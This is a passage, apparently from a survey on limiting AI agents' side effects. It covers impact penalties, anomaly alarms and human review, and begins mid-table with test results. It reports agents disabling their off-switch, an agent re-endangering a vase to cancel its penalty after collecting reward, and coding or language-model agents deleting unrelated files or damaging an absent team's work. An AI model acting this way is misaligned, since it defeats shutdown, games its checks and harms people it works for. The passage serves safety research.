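| Bumping into a person | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| Disabling the agent's off-switch | Passed | Failed | Failed |
| Saving a vase, then putting it back in danger | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

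Relative reachability failed the off-switch test because it penalizes only losses of ability, and avoiding shutdown is a gain. In the vase test, it compared the world with one where the agent had never acted and the vase had broken. The agent collected its reward for saving the vase, then put the vase back on the conveyor belt to cancel the penalty. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used their design choices.

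How well attainable utility preservation works also depends on its settings. A version that compared the world with its starting state stopped the pallet, and a version without a model of delayed effects disabled the off-switch. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task.

In one of the tests, five random auxiliary goals were enough, which is less surprising in a tiny world where a random goal gives a value to every possible state, including those with the crate in the corner. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that impact measures work only in fairly simple environments, partly because they require the state to be observable. Worn gears would reduce a robot's ability to do almost anything, but the penalty would need a model that predicts wear, and an engineer with such a model could simply list wear as a constraint. A toxic by-product in the waste leaves the laboratory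 just as able to make other compounds, so the penalty would miss it. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes a similar criticism, that these penalties protect the agent's own options, not those of the people it might harm.

Recent tests on language-model agents have used penalties that depend on a known harm. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could do favours that damaged the work of an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours reduced the share that did damage from 43.9% to 24.1% in cases designed as traps, while the share of favours granted fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) points out that attainable utility preservation gives no principled way to choose the penalty weight λ and no guarantee on the rate of harm. Overman and Bayati's method raises λ after each observed harm and lowers it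 after safe actions. In a text-based game with a target of 10%, it had violations in 10.9% of steps, compared with 21.5% without the penalty. But it can learn only from harms that somebody observes, and they consider it poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

### Alarms and human review

Anomaly detection monitors measurements that are not constraints and raises an alarm when one looks unusual. An accelerometer on the motor might pick up the vibration that comes before wear, and an unexpected peak in a chemical analysis might reveal the by-product.

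False alarms limit how many measurements a team can watch. If 20 independent sensors each give a false alarm in 1% of runs, about seven runs in 40 would have at least one. Lowering each sensor's rate to 0.1% would cut that to about one run in 40, but a reading would then have to be about 3.3 standard deviations from normal to trigger an alarm, instead of 2.6, so smaller harms would go unnoticed. The search also deliberately tries new settings, where harmless readings can look unusual. If the team keeps updating its definition of normal from the search's own data, a harm that grows slowly may never trigger an alarm.

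People can recognize a harm that nobody listed, but they have little time to look. Amodei and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose users can't spend hours inspecting every office, so its training relies on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. Those signals may miss the side effects that a careful inspection would find. A good result can also discourage inspection. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases where a coding agent completes its task but also does damage, such as deleting unrelated files, and warns that the apparent success may reassure users. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that checking whether an agent reached its goal is not enough to measure such damage, and provides 201 tasks that also record changes the user did not authorize.

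A reviewer who vetoed half the harmful settings beforehand would reduce the 33% to about 18%. Inspections between runs can limit the damage from the rest. If a mechanic opens the gearbox after every ten runs, an unlisted source of wear can act for at most ten runs before the mechanic has a chance to see it. The stimulation patient would need a mood assessment every few weeks, and the setting would have to stay unchanged in between so that a decline could be traced to it.
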